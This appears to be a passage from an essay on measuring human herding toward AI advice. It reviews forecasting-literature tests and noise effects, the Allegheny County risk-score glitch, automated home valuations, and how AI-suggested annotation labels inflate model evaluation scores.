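A person who moves 80% of the way to the AI's figure passes the test perfectly. One who moves 30% of the way looks like a contrarian, even though the AI clearly influenced them. Ordinary underuse of advice and never having seen the AI's figure (the first row of the table) both produce an "anti-herding" result, although the term suggests a deliberate wish to stand out.

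A researcher therefore has to know which figure each forecaster saw, and when. This is easy if a program shows everyone the same number and logs it, but harder with a chatbot, which may give two forecasters different answers to the same question.

### Noise can look like herding or its opposite

Clements (2018), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, identified noise in forecasts as another problem. Noise here means differences between forecasters that don't reflect useful private information. It could come from a careless slip, a poor model or a personal belief about long-run growth.

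Suppose a forecaster's best estimate equals the consensus, but random noise moves the published figure up or down. When the figure is above the consensus, noise has pushed it up, so it will tend to be too high, and likewise too low when it is below. The forecaster therefore seems to exaggerate their differences from others, though they may be paying no attention to anyone.

Clements shows this with a regression version of the test, which predicts the forecast error (outcome minus forecast) from the gap between the forecast and the consensus. A negative slope indicates anti-herding. In a model where nobody herds, the slope is

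−(variance of the noise)/(variance of the gap)

If the standard deviation is 10 points for the gap and 5 for the noise, the slope is −25/100, or −0.25, which looks like anti-herding.

Even a little noise can hide herding. In the last row of the table, people give the AI a weight of 0.9 and the test result is 42%. If their published figures contained random errors of about 1 point, the result would be 50%. Rounding to the nearest 5 would add more noise than that.

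Noise has the opposite effect on another common test, which is based on how people revise their forecasts. The test indicates herding if forecasters above the consensus tend to come down and those below it tend to go up. But a forecast that noise has pushed too high will probably come down next time even without herding. This is the same problem as second-look drift in judge-advisor experiments.

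Clements applied both tests to forecasts of US inflation and economic growth. For inflation, the revision test indicated herding for around 60% of forecasters, while the error regression indicated anti-herding for about half. Herding and anti-herding can hardly both be that common in the same group, but noise would produce this pattern. Clements also adapted a third test that noise alone can't distort, and it rejected independence for relatively few forecasters.

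### What the tests have found among forecasters

Most studies using the overshoot test have found evidence of anti-herding. Bernhardt and colleagues concluded that financial analysts overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information. Naujoks and colleagues found the same among German analysts from 1994 to 2005, with a test result of about 60%. *Housing Starts in Canada, Japan, and the United States* (Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann, 2012) analysed more than 20,000 forecasts of how many homes builders would start and found anti-herding in all three countries.

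Jegadeesh and Kim (2007), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, reached the opposite conclusion using stock recommendations. Share prices reacted more strongly when an analyst's new recommendation moved away from the consensus than when it moved closer. Investors apparently thought that analysts who moved toward the consensus were partly following others, so their recommendations contained less new information. The results don't necessarily conflict, because an analyst might copy others when recommending whether to buy a share and still exaggerate small differences when forecasting earnings.

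More recent data show how much the choice of test matters. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt studied forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar, using data up to 2024. The revision test indicated herding in 86% of cases when they assumed forecasters knew the current consensus, but in 44% when they used an earlier consensus that forecasters could certainly have seen. Tests based on forecast errors pointed more often to anti-herding. Allayioti and Garratt attribute most of the differences between forecasters to differing views and noise.

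All of these studies measure the influence of other people's forecasts, which may differ from the influence of an AI's. A forecaster who depends on a reputation for original thinking has a reason to avoid the consensus, but might have no reason to avoid a private AI suggestion. The AI's figure could also be more accurate than the forecaster's, in which case the test would classify substantial influence as anti-herding. I would therefore not take the findings on financial analysts as evidence that forecasters resist AI.

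### When a glitch supplies the experiment

Sometimes an accident changes what an AI displays, and researchers can use that change in place of random assignment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines one such accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most families. If the score for the predicted risk of a child being removed from home was 18 or more, the tool also labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

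A glitch gave the tool some wrong inputs, often because database queries returned zeros. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were much too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated what the scores should have been.

Measuring the effect of the displayed score requires comparing families with the same correct score but different displayed scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this for families that should have had the mandatory label. Workers investigated these families at about the same rate whatever score was displayed, even when the removal score shown was more than 12 points too low, so a wrongly low score evidently didn't reassure them much.

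They also compared families with the same displayed score but different correct scores. Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. The workers clearly had other information and used it well, since families whose scores were too low were also much more likely to receive services after an investigation. But this comparison doesn't measure the score's influence, because workers who moved their own estimates halfway toward every displayed score would still investigate the riskier families more often.

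Wrongly high scores may have had more effect. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label and 57% of those that had it by mistake. But the correct scores for the mislabelled families were often fairly high too, so it is unclear how much of the 57% was due to the label.

The glitch's errors were also not random, because returning zeros distorts the scores of families with long records most. Workers could read the correct records in the county's data system, so the score was likely to be most wrong where they had the best evidence against it. An AI that errs where people have no other evidence could mislead them far more.

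After the tool arrived, the investigation rate for families whose correct score called for the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%. The rate was no lower for families whose displayed score was wrongly low, although it should have been if the displayed score caused the increase. Those families may have looked riskier in other ways, or something else may have changed when the tool arrived, but De-Arteaga and colleagues know of no change in policy or in the kinds of calls.

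Call workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the tool showed them only a number. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if it had also shown its inputs, workers might have noticed the glitch, or they might have trusted those inputs and stopped reading the original records. The second possibility seems particularly relevant to AI systems that summarise a file for the person judging it.

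People's arithmetic mistakes can supply similar variation. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and tended to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. That looks like a preference for errors in one direction, but to be sure, one would need to know what sentences the judges would have given without a recommendation.

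### Home valuations

Automated home valuations pose the same problem. Sale prices closely follow the estimates on property websites, but they would do so even if nobody read the estimates, because buyers' offers and the estimates both depend on a home's size and location.

An error unrelated to the home could separate the estimate's effect on the sale price from the effect of the home's own features. Suppose a website's software misreads the floor area of a random set of homes and values them $20,000 too high. If those homes sell for $3,000 more than similar homes with correct estimates, the estimate has a weight of 3,000/20,000, or 0.15. A routine software update would be less reliable for this purpose, because the new version might raise estimates for homes with good views, and buyers would have paid more for the views anyway.

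Herding would also make the website look more accurate than it is. For example, a home that would have sold for $300,000 with no estimate might sell for $303,000 because the website estimated $320,000. The estimate was $20,000 too high, but comparing it with the sale price would give an error of $17,000.

### Labels that people make with the AI's help

The same distortion can be much larger when people see an AI's suggestions while labeling data. Researchers and companies pay annotators to sort text into categories, such as offensive or not offensive, and often treat those labels as the correct answers when they test an AI. To save effort, many now have a language model propose each label and ask a person to approve or change it.

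*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment on giving annotators a model's suggestions, with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations of subjective material. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but did make them more confident. People adopted the suggestions often enough to shift the overall mix of labels toward the model's.

When the researchers tested the model against these labels, its F1 scores rose, by as much as 0.56 on some labels. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds.

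Such a large increase is possible without any change to the model. Suppose a model labels 20 of 100 comments as sarcastic, and people working alone also label 20, but only 5 comments are on both lists. The model's F1 is 5/20, or 0.25. Now suppose people see the model's labels and accept them in 60% of the cases where they would have disagreed. They add 9 of the 15 comments that only the model labeled sarcastic, and drop 9 of the 15 that only they would have labeled sarcastic. Both lists still have 20 comments, but now 14 are on both, so F1 is 14/20, or 0.7.

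Herding raises agreement most for poor models, because people disagree with them more often and so have more labels to change. If people adopt half of the suggestions they would have disagreed with, a model that matches 90% of their unaided labels will match 95% of their final labels, and one that matches 40% will match 70%.

The practice also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two models each match people's unaided yes-or-no labels 60% of the time, and their disagreements with people are unrelated. If annotators see the first model's suggestions and adopt half of those they would have disagreed with, its match rate rises to 80%. The second model's rate falls to 56%, because some of the labels it used to match have changed.

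Some of this movement could be an improvement, since annotators get tired and a suggestion may help them catch a careless mistake. This argument is strongest when the question has a correct answer. When annotators judge something like whether a comment is offensive, their disagreement is part of what the researcher wants to measure, and a suggestion can erase it without correcting any mistake.

Annotators' impressions don't help much in telling herding from independent agreement. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), people who used a language model's suggestions to identify the topics of documents grew more comfortable with the suggestions over time and found that they matched much of their own thinking. They also worried that the model reacted too strongly to particular words and produced labels that were too broad. A suggestion may match what someone thinks because the model got it right, or because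 they read the suggestion before they had finished thinking.

Organisations that label data can avoid most of the problem cheaply by having people label a random sample of the material without suggestions and testing the AI only on that sample. About 370 items are enough to estimate an accuracy near 60% to within 5 percentage points. The organisation could also run an experiment by comparing these labels with the ones people made with suggestions, which would show how far the AI had shifted people's labels.
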